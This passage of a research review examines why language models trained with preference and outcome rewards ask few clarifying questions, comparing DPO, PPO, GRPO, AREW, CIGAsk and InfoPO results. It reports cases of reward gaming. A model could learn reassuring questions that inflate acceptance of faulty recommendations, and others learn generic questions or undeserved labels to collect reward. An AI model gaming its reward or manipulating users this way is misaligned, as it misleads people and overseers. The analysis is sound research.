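Researchers now commonly attribute the shortage of clarifying questions to raters judging one reply at a time, but with different degrees of confidence. Laidlaw and colleagues write that rating single replies discourages clarifying questions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy say only that it is possibly the reason models ask so few. Their caution seems right, because raters might reject questions for other reasons.

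Raters might dislike being questioned. That would explain a question's low score in a single-reply test as well as a short horizon would. To tell the two explanations apart, we could show the same raters the same question, first alone and then with the user's reply and the finished report. If they still preferred a direct guess, the short horizon would not be the problem.

The closest recent evidence suggests that people don't mind good questions once they see the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. This group was more satisfied and accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. Part of the difference may come from better recommendations, since only the first group's were matched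 to stated preferences.

The same experiment shows a risk in letting users rate whole conversations. Some recommendations broke a requirement the user had stated, such as installation within a week. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these, compared with 39% in the other group. They also spent less time reading, about 55 seconds compared with 81. Answering questions raised acceptance of correct recommendations by 15 percentage points and of faulty ones by 13. A model trained to maximise acceptance would therefore get almost as much extra reward for asking questions before a faulty recommendation as before a correct one, and might learn to ask questions that reassure people.

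Raters may also find it hard to tell good questions from bad ones in advance. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), two people agreed 88% of the time on whether a question addressed a need that the task hadn't mentioned. Two language models used as raters had an agreement of 0.88 on which of two questions went further beyond the request, but only 0.56 on which would be better to ask next. Preference labels for questions could therefore be noisy even if no rater disliked questions.

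Preference training also starts from habits that the model learned by imitating examples. In UltraChat, the dataset that Shaikh and colleagues used for this imitation stage, only 11.8% of conversations contained any question from the assistant. More imitation training didn't make Mistral's questions match the human supporters' any better or worse, so the researchers don't attribute the decline that followed to it. But imitation can still leave a model with a low starting rate of asking, which the penalty for moving away from the starting model then helps to preserve. If a model starts by asking 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the question, it should end up asking only 37% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

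Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, found that supervised fine-tuning on examples quickly improved a model's decisions about whether to ask or answer. Its final answers remained much less accurate, even when it had made the right decision, because it often misinterpreted the user's reply. A model with this weakness gains less from asking, regardless of how raters judge questions.

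### The same failure without a policy gradient

DPO provides a direct test of whether the policy gradient is to blame, because it learns from pairs of replies without sampling rollouts. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ to the prompt $x$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

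where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose a fraction $s$ of raters prefer the question to the report. Averaged over the raters, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\cdot)=s$ for the pair with the question as $y^+$. If these are the only two replies, and the model's chance of asking is $p$, up or down from $p_0$ at the start, this gives

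$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $p_0=0.5$, $s=0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the chance of asking is 1.7%, the same as with a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Both methods fit the same votes, so perfect training would give both the same policy.

The experiments support this. In the Llama 7B models, DPO reduced follow-up questions slightly more than PPO did, and both made clarifications match the human ones less well. CollabLLM's results also support it, because both algorithms improved once the reward accounted for later turns. On document editing, the engagement score rose from 46 to 78 with PPO and to 92 with a version of DPO that generates new replies during training. PPO produced slightly better documents and code, while DPO did better at mathematics. The two started from different fine-tuned models, so these differences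 don't show which algorithm is better at learning to ask.

Policy gradients do not explain why models trained on single-reply preferences ask too few questions. Replacing PPO with DPO leaves the problem in place, while changing the information given to the raters or the reward model reduces it under either algorithm. It is less clear how much single-reply preference training contributes to the low rate of asking in commercial models, because most of the evidence concerns small open models and systems from 2023 to 2025. Zheng and colleagues also note that assistants now increasingly ask questions before they answer.

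A reward that covers the whole interaction does not guarantee that training will succeed either. The PPO assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained in Minecraft shared the player's true reward from beginning to end, but it still learned to build almost nothing.

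## Training language models on final outcomes

A pretrained language model should learn to ask questions more easily than the Minecraft assistant, because it can already phrase a question and can often use the answer. To test this, researchers run whole conversations, with a program or another model as the user, and score only the final result.

Training on final outcomes could fall short at several points. A model that rarely asks questions has to discover that asking improves the final outcome. It then has to keep asking through many further updates that also reward everything else it does. It also has to learn which questions are worth asking, which can be hard even when its instructions force it to ask something on every turn. We can't infer much about one of these abilities from an experiment on another. Researchers have learned the most about how models choose questions.

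### Higher scores without better questions

Zou and colleagues, who proved the theorem about self-locking, also looked for self-locking in training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with PPO on several tasks, giving a reward only at the end of each episode.

In one task, preference estimation, the agent must work out how much a user cares about each of several film qualities. The agent sees a list of films with a score for every quality. It picks two films and two or three qualities, and a program returns the film the user would prefer based on those qualities alone. The agent then writes a new estimate of the user's preferences. After at most ten turns, it gets a reward of 1 if its estimate has moved close enough to the truth, and 0 otherwise.

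The researchers considered a question pointless if one film scored higher than the other on all the chosen qualities, because any user would prefer that film. This test is easy to pass. If there are two qualities and their scores are unrelated, neither film in a random pair will score higher on both about half the time. The researchers measured how well the agent used the replies by how much closer each update brought its estimate to the truth.

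In the other main task, MediQ, the agent reads a short description of a patient and chooses among four answers to a medical question. Before choosing, it can question the patient, played by another language model. Each question is measured by the number of new clinical facts in the reply. Updating is measured by how much the agent's confidence in the right answer grows relative to its confidence in the strongest wrong one.

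Training raised Qwen's success rate from 15% to 24% on preference estimation with two qualities at a time, and from 39% to 50.5% on MediQ. But Qwen got only slightly better at using the replies, and its questions became no more informative, and sometimes less.

The extra reward on MediQ therefore seems to have come largely from something other than better questions. To test this, Zou and colleagues replaced every patient reply with "Unknown".

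| | Real replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% | 10.75 points |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% | 5.50 points |

The model's score without any information from the patient rose by 25 points, more than its score with real replies did. The model had mainly become better at answering from the initial description. It also became more consistent with its first judgement, on a measure that rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

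Part of this may be harmless, because a model that can work out more from the description has less to gain from the patient's replies. But that doesn't explain why its questions failed to improve while it still got about four cases in ten wrong. The figures also need some caution, because the trained model's 61% is well above the 50.5% the paper gives for Qwen after PPO in its main results. The two numbers may come from different training runs.

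A further test supports the explanation that poor use of the replies hides the value of good questions. Zou and colleagues kept the agent's questions fixed but had hand-written rules or a stronger model do the updating from the replies. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with reward than when the agent did its own updating. The earlier experiments with games showed the same chicken-and-egg problem.

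In preference estimation, ordinary PPO reached 24%, while AREW, a training method that keeps the same outcome reward but shifts credit towards informative questions, reached 46%. Better questions would have raised the reward, so PPO's weak questioning looks like a learning failure.

The researchers report that self-locking can also arise with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that limits the change in the probability of a whole reply instead of each token. However, they trained with these methods for only 100 steps, half as long as with PPO, and used groups of three rollouts. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time, all three rollouts get the same score in 52% of groups. Those groups provide no signal, so training with larger groups might work better.

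These experiments can't show whether training makes a model ask less often, because the instructions require a question on every other turn. They can only show whether training makes the model ask worse questions or ignore the replies.

### Learning what to ask about a picture

Ordinary policy-gradient training can also improve a model's questions a great deal, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* found with a model that helps people describe pictures. The researchers started from detailed descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into at least 20 facts, and the researchers hid between 1 and 15 of them. The language model then turned the rest into a short request. One request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole but leaves out the black horse and buggy on the sign.

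The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questions a simulated user who knows the full description of the picture. The assistant then writes its own description, and another model checks which of the missing facts it contains. The reward is the fraction of missing facts recovered, so six out of eight gives a reward of 0.75.

The researchers trained the model with a simplified version of GRPO. They used 32 conversations about each request and, as usual, gave equal credit to every token the assistant wrote, including its private reasoning. They added no reward for individual questions, no penalty for moving away from the starting model and no bonus for randomness. If equal credit prevented a model from learning to ask good questions, this method should have failed.

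One assistant trained with patient users, who answered every question, and another trained with impatient users, who could stop answering partway through. The table shows the share of missing facts that each assistant recovered when tested with a patient user on 78 new requests.

| Assistant | No questions | One question per missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6% | 78.2% |
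| Trained with impatient users | 18.2% | 76.4% |

With the same number of questions, the trained assistants recovered almost three times as many facts. When they couldn't ask, they did little or no better than the untrained model, so they hadn't simply learned to guess what such pictures usually contain.

Training with impatient users did not teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, as the researchers had hoped it would. When test users could stop early, this assistant recovered 65.9% of the facts, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users.

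Several differences could explain why questions improved here but not in Zou and colleagues' experiments. The assistant can use most answers here by copying them into the description, whereas in preference estimation it has to turn a choice between two films into better estimates for several qualities at once. The reward here also rises with every fact recovered, so one better question usually makes a visible difference, while a better estimate of someone's taste in films can still earn nothing if it falls short of the threshold. Groups of 32 conversations also give a much better comparison than groups of three.

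The same features make this outcome reward unusually favourable, because it comes close to counting useful answers. By contrast, the score for a report about the right Cambridge office would also depend on the writing, the figures and everything else the model had to get right.

The reward also had no penalty for the user's effort, and the trained assistants' questions were about 22–37 words longer than the untrained model's. Many covered a whole topic instead of one property. The simulated user was told to give one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to the assistant trained with patient users contained two or more missing facts. Some of the assistant's success may therefore have come from asking broad questions of a simulator that gave more details than instructed.

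### The test with people

The researchers ran a preregistered study to see whether the improvement carried over to real users. Each of 76 participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. An image generator then made a picture from the assistant's description. Each participant did three rounds with the untrained model and three with the model trained with patient users.

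The researchers measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the content of a text or picture as a list of numbers. The gains in the table are increases in similarity over the participant's original request, on a scale where identical items score 1.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
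| Gain in similarity between descriptions | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity between picture and photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained assistant improved the match about twice as much while asking fewer questions and taking less time, although people read and wrote more words. Its advantage was clearest when participants answered three to five questions and was not significant when they answered none or one, which again suggests that the benefit came from the questions.

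The differences in similarity are small, and we can't infer from them whether participants would have preferred the pictures. On one measure, which compares the written description directly with the photograph, both assistants did worse than the participant's original request, though the trained one did better than the other.

The study shows that outcome training can teach a model what to ask, and that this can help people. But the researchers built in the decision to ask, so the policy gradient never had to make a question more likely than an immediate answer. During training, the assistant had to ask one question for every missing fact, unless the user stopped first. On each turn, it was instructed to ask about whatever was still unclear and would matter most to the user. In the test with people, it asked on every turn and the participant decided when to stop.

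The researchers also ran simulated tests in which the assistant could choose whether to keep asking questions. Before each question, they prompted it to continue if anything that could matter to the user was still unclear, but the untrained model rarely asked. In tests with patient users, the assistant trained on patient users asked about 6.7 questions per request, and the other trained assistant asked about 3.8. These requests were missing an average of 8.6 facts.

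Practice at asking good questions therefore made the model more willing to ask, even though its reward had never depended on whether it asked. The trained assistants still stopped too early, recovering on average 7–13 percentage points less than when they had to ask a question for every fact. We can't attribute this shortfall to the policy gradient, because the training didn't include the decision to stop.

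### Losing the second question

Khebour and Krishnaswamy studied that decision in a shopping game where they could calculate how many questions each conversation needed. A customer refers to an item in a shop, such as "that jacket", and the model has to identify it from a list of candidates with details such as brand, price and position. On each turn, the model can choose an item or ask about one attribute, which a program answers truthfully. The model can ask up to three questions. Its reward is 1 for the right item or −1 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for each question.

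Another program counted the questions needed by repeatedly asking about the attribute that best divided the remaining items. Of 2,483 test conversations, 1,701 needed no question, 550 needed one and 184 needed two. The other 48 needed at least three, or had items that the available attributes didn't distinguish.

Asking earns a much higher reward than guessing when the answer would identify the correct item. With two items left, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking and then choosing correctly earns 0.9.

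Without training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 52% of the conversations that didn't need one, but in only 26% of those that did. Most of its questions offered to do something, such as add an item to the cart. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 when it was told to answer immediately.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy therefore first trained the model to imitate the program's decisions in about 30,000 conversations. The model then asked a question in every conversation that needed one and in no others. This decision is fairly easy, because the list contains only one item when no question is necessary. Deciding whether to ask again after the first answer is harder.

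They then trained this model further with three reinforcement learning methods, using five random seeds for each. GRPO updated the model on groups of four rollouts. ArCHer has a critic that estimates the value of each whole message, and in this version the critic also chose between asking and answering. Their own method, BACE, trains only that choice. The table shows how often each model asked exactly as many questions as the conversation needed.

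| Questions needed | Imitation only | GRPO | ArCHer | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Two | 89.1% | 70.2% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Three or more | 66.7% | 35.0% | 34.2% | 83.3% |
| Average reward, all conversations | 0.938 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.940 |

GRPO's average for two questions obscures one very bad run. After about 8,000 training conversations, that model stopped asking second questions. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed more, and its average reward had fallen to 0.881. This is a learning failure, because the reward function did not change and the model started with a policy that earned more.

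The other runs also fell below the imitation model, which asked the right number of questions in 67% of the conversations that needed three or more. The five GRPO runs averaged 35%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which is too small for any of the five to have reached 67%.

One likely reason is that the model got little practice at asking again. Only about 9% of the training conversations needed a second question, and 1.6% needed a third. GRPO also provides no learning signal when all four rollouts earn the same reward, which must have happened often with a model that was already accurate. A full pass through 11,035 conversations produced only 38–66 updates, so a few unlucky samples could have had a large effect that longer training might have reversed.

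On a separate set of 960 conversations, the same five GRPO runs failed to ask in an average of 20% of the ambiguous cases, with a standard deviation of 44.7 percentage points. Five runs would give exactly these figures if four always asked and one never did. It is unclear why one model would never ask in this set when all five always asked at least one question in the main test.

ArCHer's five runs were more alike. All did worse than the imitation model on conversations that needed two or more questions, mostly because they answered when they should have asked one more question. The critic that made this choice learns by estimating values, so this kind of failure can occur without a policy gradient.

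### Training only the choice to ask

BACE leaves the imitation model unchanged. On each turn, that model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and a separately trained chooser picks one. A program tracks which items the customer's replies have ruled out and gives the chooser a list of the rest. Because the chooser has its own weights, training it when to ask can't make the questions worse.

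BACE also teaches the chooser about both options before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers tried both asking and answering at every point in 150 conversations, and trained the chooser to predict the reward of each option and the difference between the two. This preparation alone gave an average reward of 0.881, and reinforcement learning then brought all five runs to about 0.940.

BACE only matched imitation, but it was much more reliable than GRPO. Its five runs agreed on all but two of the 2,483 test conversations. In each run, more than 99% of decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item was still possible. A programmer could have written this rule directly, since the chooser already had the list of remaining items.

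It is hard to tell which part of BACE made the difference. Unlike GRPO, it had that list, tried both options deliberately, and made about 28,000 updates. It also needed more than five times as much computing time. In a smaller experiment, though, BACE did improve on a weaker imitation model, earning 0.945 after 2,000 training conversations, compared with the imitation model's 0.908.

### Collapse in longer tasks

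Questions could also disappear as part of a more general collapse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks that didn't involve asking a user questions: choosing between slot machines, pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, crossing a slippery frozen lake and buying products on a simulated shopping site.

Agents trained with either PPO or GRPO improved at first on the slot machines and in Sokoban, but their performance later collapsed. Early in training, an agent reasoned about the slot machines in varied ways. Later it repeated the same phrases, a pattern the researchers call an "echo trap". On the shopping site, both algorithms kept working, probably because the model was already good at the task.

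The rewards often became more uniform before their average fell. On the frozen lake task with PPO, their spread dropped sharply around step 40, and their average collapsed around step 90. If this happened in training with a user, the rollouts might all guess or all ask in the same way, leaving little difference between them to compare.

One remedy was to train only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. With PPO on the frozen lake task, keeping the most varied 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. The remedy helped less with GRPO.

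In principle, this filter could also help a model learn to ask questions. It would keep requests whose rewards vary widely, such as the one about the Cambridge office, and drop many clear requests, which mainly train the model to answer directly. But it would also drop ambiguous requests for which every guess failed and no rollout contained a question, and those are the requests where the model most needs to learn.

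*RAGEN* also tracked the length of the agents' written reasoning, which, like a question, earns no reward by itself. Over 200 training steps, it fell from 307 tokens to 90 in Sokoban and from 66 to 18 with the slot machines. This did little harm in Sokoban, because agents without any reasoning did about as well. With the slot machines, agents that reasoned succeeded on 100% of a new set of choices, compared with 81% for those that didn't, so short reasoning was apparently enough. Training on outcomes may therefore shorten an intermediate step without removing its benefit.

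### Can a model discover asking?

None of the experiments with questions tested whether a model that seldom asks can learn on its own that asking helps. Zou and colleagues' main tasks required questions, the image assistant had to ask during training, and Khebour and Krishnaswamy started reinforcement learning from a model that already asked. These choices make sense, since training can't reinforce questions the model never asks, but under-learning seems most likely in the models they leave out, those that seldom ask.

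Training the original Qwen model on the final reward alone in the shopping game could provide a direct test. The model asked a question in about a quarter of the ambiguous conversations, but only a handful of its questions were about which item the customer meant, so training would have very few useful questions to reinforce.

A small number of examples would largely solve that problem. After imitating the program in 150 conversations, the model asked a question in nearly all the conversations that needed one and in few others. It handled the rest of the conversation much less well, finding the right item in only a third of the conversations that needed two or more questions.

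Zou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B more freedom in a customer-service test, where it had to fix problems with people's phone service. It could use the company's tools to look things up and make changes, or ask the customer, played by GPT-4o, to run checks and repairs. During PPO training, the model relied increasingly on the customer and used the company's tools less. This solved some problems early on, but those that required the company's tools remained hard, and the average reward was only 0.20 after 70 steps.

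Here outcome training led the model to involve the user more, although mostly by giving instructions. The training seems to have reinforced whichever behaviour most easily earned reward at the start, which may be guessing if a model already guesses well but asks poor questions.

### Small models, helpful users and few runs

The models in these experiments have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. A larger model should use answers better, which makes questions more valuable from the start, but it may also guess better without asking. General ability is a poor guide to performance on these tasks. Without this training, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74.7% on MediQ, well above the trained Qwen model's 50.5%, but on preference estimation with two qualities it scored 17.1%, below Qwen's 24%.

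The users were also unusually helpful. The program in the shopping game always answered correctly, and the simulated user in the picture task had a complete description to consult. The human participants could look at the target photograph throughout, so they could check almost any detail the assistant asked about. But people who want a report or a piece of software often haven't yet decided on the details an assistant would ask about.

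Finally, results can vary greatly between runs. Zou and colleagues trained Llama with PPO on a version of preference estimation where every question covers all the qualities. The model scored 55 with eight qualities but only 6 with six, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. Both image assistants were trained with a single random seed. In the shopping game, the model stopped asking second questions in only one of five GRPO runs. If that rate is typical, a study with one run would miss the problem four times out of five.

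## Rewards and credit designed for questions

If the final score is too weak a signal, a developer can reward the question itself. Trinh and colleagues rewarded questions that identified a gap in the task, which works only if somebody has listed the gaps in advance. Newer rewards are based on estimates of how much each question helped. Researchers can also leave out parts of these rewards to test why training on the final score alone produces so few good questions.

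### CIGAsk

In September 2026, Li, Wu and Meng introduced CIGAsk, which trains a model with GRPO to answer questions about financial reports. One question, about a company's operating loss carryforward, is ambiguous because the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can answer immediately or ask the user up to three clarifying questions first. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended year. The final answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its words match the correct answer.

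CIGAsk adds a reward for each clarifying question. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, calculates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is

$$0.3\,\big[\log P(y^*\mid h)-\log P(y^*\mid h\setminus u)\big],$$

where $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h$ is the conversation so far and $h\setminus u$ is the same conversation without the reply. The difference in brackets can't go below −0.5 or above 2. If the reply "Massachusetts" raises the probability of the right report from 0.5 to 1, the question earns 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21. Asking about the department earns nothing, so CIGAsk avoids the main weakness of plain information gain, but it requires the correct answer to every training task.

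CIGAsk also adds a bonus at the end of the rollout, which depends on whether annotators considered the request ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking, or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly.

The table shows Li, Wu and Meng's results from training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with and without each addition. About 16% of the test questions were ambiguous.

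| Reward in training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Average answer score | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| With the information reward | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| With the ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| With both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 | 0.768 |

### What the ablation suggests about the cause

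The model never asked clarifying questions before reinforcement learning, and training on the final answer alone raised that rate slightly above zero. The model trained with the ambiguity bonus gave better final answers than the one trained without it, so a policy that asked much more often would have scored higher under the final-answer reward too. Training with that reward did not find such a policy, which looks like a learning failure.

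Part of it may still be an objective failure, because Li, Wu and Meng also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, with $\beta=0.08$. Suppose the starting model asks about one ambiguous request in 1,000, and asking would raise its score by 0.4. By our earlier formula for this penalty, even a perfect learner would ask only 13% of the time. The ambiguity bonus adds 0.6 to the advantage of asking, which raises that rate to over 99%. These figures are only rough, because GRPO rescales rewards. But the bonus may have worked partly by outweighing the penalty, and a smaller penalty might have achieved some of the same effect without any ambiguity labels.

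The information reward did little by itself because CIGAsk turns it into an advantage by comparing each question's reward with the average for the other questions about the same request. This favours better questions over worse ones, but on average it doesn't favour asking over answering. If only one of the five rollouts contains a question, that question gets no adjustment. The information reward can therefore make asking more common only indirectly, by improving the questions until they raise the final score.

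The ambiguity bonus has the opposite weakness, because it rewards the model for any question it asks. Li, Wu and Meng found this in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, which asked about equally often with and without the information reward. Without that reward, its answers after asking scored close to zero.

With both additions, the 7-billion-parameter model asked a clarifying question for about 26% of clear requests. Because clear requests are so common, they accounted for about six in ten of its questions. If a request has probability $q$ of being ambiguous, the bonus averages $0.6q-0.3$ for asking and $-0.3q$ for answering, so it favours asking whenever $q$ is above one third, regardless of how much harm a wrong answer would do. However, a Gemma 2 model trained in the same way asked fewer needless questions, with a question for about 81% of ambiguous requests and only about 3% of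 clear ones.

Each of these results comes from a single training run, and the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Li, Wu and Meng changed the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, the average answer score fell from 0.795 to about 0.70. That is lower than the 0.736 they got with no bonus, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs. The effect on asking is more reliable, since the model asked questions in response to at least 68% of ambiguous requests with every size of bonus.

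### Who measures the information

Li, Wu and Meng froze the copy of the model that calculates the information reward because they worried that the reward would otherwise change as the model did. To test this, they let the model in training calculate the reward. It then asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its answers after asking scored 0.359. It did worse than a model trained without the information reward. Again, there was only one run of each kind, and other methods described below let the model score its own questions without such a decline.

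The reward also depends on the simulated user. Replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the simulator made little difference, but with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. In a check of eight conversations, the larger Qwen simulator always gave replies that fitted what the user wanted, while the smaller one did so only once. In one mismatch, the smaller simulator answered "Fiscal Year 2019" when the user wanted the change between two quarters. A good question can lose reward if it gets a wrong reply, so training with a poor simulator can make a model less likely to ask.

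### Moving credit between turns

AREW, which Zou and colleagues developed to break self-locking, shifts credit by labelling turns as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). In the film task, a question is bad if every user would give the same answer. An update to the model's beliefs is good if the model's stated confidence moves towards the truth, and bad if it moves away.

If a rollout has $n_+$ good turns and $n_-$ bad ones, AREW replaces the advantage $A_t$ of each turn with

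$$A_t+\lambda u_t,\qquad u_t=\begin{cases}1/n_+ & \text{if the turn is good}\\-1/n_- & \text{if it is bad}\\0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a successful rollout has an advantage of 0.4 and contains three good questions and one bad one. With $\lambda=0.3$, each good question gets 0.5 and the bad one gets 0.1. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.6, the good questions get −0.5 and the bad one −0.9. Training still discourages the good questions after a failure, but less than before.

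The adjustments in a rollout add up to zero, so the model can't increase the total by asking more questions. But AREW makes no adjustment when a rollout has no bad turns or no good ones. It can help a model choose among questions in tasks that require them, as most of these tasks did, but it doesn't train a model that never asks questions to start asking them.

The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of the tasks.

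| Task and model | PPO | AREW on questions | AREW on questions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, two qualities, Qwen | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Films, three qualities, Qwen | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Films, three qualities, Llama | 11.0 | 73.0 | 77.7 |
| Medical questions, Qwen | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Harder device faults, Qwen | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

AREW scored higher than PPO in all 28 comparisons in the main results, though by only 0.4 points in one. With three qualities, Qwen improved most when AREW also gave credit for good use of the replies, while for Llama, credit for good questions alone worked nearly as well. This fits the diagnosis that poor questions and poor use of replies each limit improvement in the other. But the belief labels use the correct answer at every turn, so AREW gets more information than PPO, and some of the improvement may come from that.

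Zou and colleagues also tested AREW with unreliable labels by flipping a share of them at random.

| Labels flipped | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, three qualities | 80.3 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 31.3 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 18.3 |
| Harder device faults | 36.0 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 23.3 | 21.3 |

The researchers describe a gradual decline in the score as more labels are wrong, but on the film task the score halves when only 10% are wrong and then rises again at 20%. When half the labels are flipped, they contain no information and the researchers' theory predicts no benefit, yet AREW still scored 12 points more than PPO on the film task. Differences of that size may therefore be chance, though the improvement from 18.3 to 80.3 is much larger.

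They also tried adding the same labels to the reward. With accurate labels, this worked almost as well as AREW, scoring 73.7 on the film task, so most of the improvement came from labelling which turns were good, however the algorithm used the labels. The two methods differed more when the labels were wrong. When the researchers changed 30% of the bad labels to good ones, the model trained on the extra reward ended up with about six times as much text labelled good as bad, compared with 1.6 times for AREW. Rewarding every good label encourages the model to collect as many as it can, including undeserved ones.

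Giving more credit to informative turns can lead a model to involve the user less. In the customer-service test, where PPO had taught the model to leave repairs to the customer, AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50. It also made the model use the company's own tools more and ask the customer to do less.

### Rewarding changes in the model's own predictions

In *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, Wang et al. (2026) designed IGPO for search agents. It gives each turn a reward equal to the increase in the model's own probability of the correct answer. This is close to CIGAsk's information reward, but the model being trained does the scoring. According to *A$^2$TGPO* (2026), which builds on IGPO, the calculation needs only one extra pass through the model per turn.

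A rollout can receive this kind of reward and still fail. In *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence over several turns, the average information reward was 4.06 for rollouts with correct answers, 2.10 for those with wrong answers in a valid format, and 2.97 for those that broke the format rules. Some of the correct answers may have come from easier tasks, so the gap between right and wrong answers doesn't show that better reading caused the success.

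InfoPO doesn't need the correct answer to calculate its information reward. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward a turn if the reply changes what the model does next. They take the model's next action, calculate its probability with the user's reply in the conversation, and compare this with its probability when the text "No information found." replaces the reply. The reward is

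$$r_t=\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big[\log\pi(y_k\mid h_t,o_t,y_{<k})-\log\pi(y_k\mid h_t,\varnothing,y_{<k})\Big],$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_L$ are the tokens of the next action, $h_t$ is the conversation before the reply, $o_t$ is the reply and $\varnothing$ is the replacement text.

This can reward information that makes no difference to the result. If the model asks about the user's department and then writes "Thanks, I'll prepare this for Finance", the user's answer has made those words much more likely, so the question earns reward even if the report is the same for every department. Kong and colleagues prove, for an idealised version, that a model must collect a minimum amount of this reward to reliably find out what the user wants. With two equally likely offices and no errors allowed, the minimum is log 2, or about 0.69, but collecting that amount doesn't guarantee success.

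InfoPO therefore combines the information reward with the final score, and gives the information reward less weight when the scores in a group differ more. The information reward has the most influence when every rollout in a group gets the same score, in which case ordinary GRPO learns nothing. Early in training, this happened in 31–38% of groups on two of the benchmarks and in 76% on a third, which has much longer conversations.

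The weighting seems to matter. Kong and colleagues compared questions about a specific missing fact, such as an order number, with general ones such as "Could you tell me more?" Among the tenth of turns with the highest information reward, 59% were specific questions and 12% were general ones. When they trained the model with a fixed weight, it started asking general questions for the reward. The shares were then 32% and 31%, and conversations grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

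Training with the information reward but without the final score did not improve the model's performance. Averaged over all tasks, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.326 before training, 0.319 after training with the information reward alone, and 0.481 after training with InfoPO.

On two benchmarks, UserRL, a comparison method without an information reward, made conversations shorter from the start of training, and Kong and colleagues say its models often acted without enough information. InfoPO first made conversations longer and then more efficient. On the benchmark with the longest conversations, InfoPO shortened them from the start, apparently because the untrained model often repeated itself. On programming tasks, InfoPO's model passed every test 43% of the time, compared with 33–35% for three other reinforcement learning methods.

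### Rewarding progress towards the user's goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate model, the clarifier, to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The clarifier calculates the average log probability per token of a written statement of the user's goal, before and after the question and reply, and its reward is the increase. If it decides not to ask, its reward is 0.

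The clarifier's reward does not depend on whether the agent completes the task, so the clarifier can earn reward by learning any detail in the written goal, whether or not the agent needs it. It is also not penalised for taking up the user's time, although a useless exchange can lower its reward by making the goal harder to predict.

Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier with a strict user simulator that reveals information only in response to a specific, relevant question, which prevents the clarifier from exploiting an overly helpful user. The reward seems to have risen because the clarifier became better at predicting the user's goal with the reply, not because it became worse at predicting the goal without it. During training, the probability it assigned to the goal without the reply only fluctuated, while the probability with the reply increased relative to it.

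The clarifier is small, with 1.7 billion parameters. Training reduced the questions it asked from an average of 4.2 per task to 1.3. The agent's success rate, averaged over retail and airline tasks, was 15.4% without a clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained one and 17.8% with the trained one. With only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the gain amounts to about two more successes in each group. The agent reached only 18.0% when it had the full goal from the start, so better questions had little room to help. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%.

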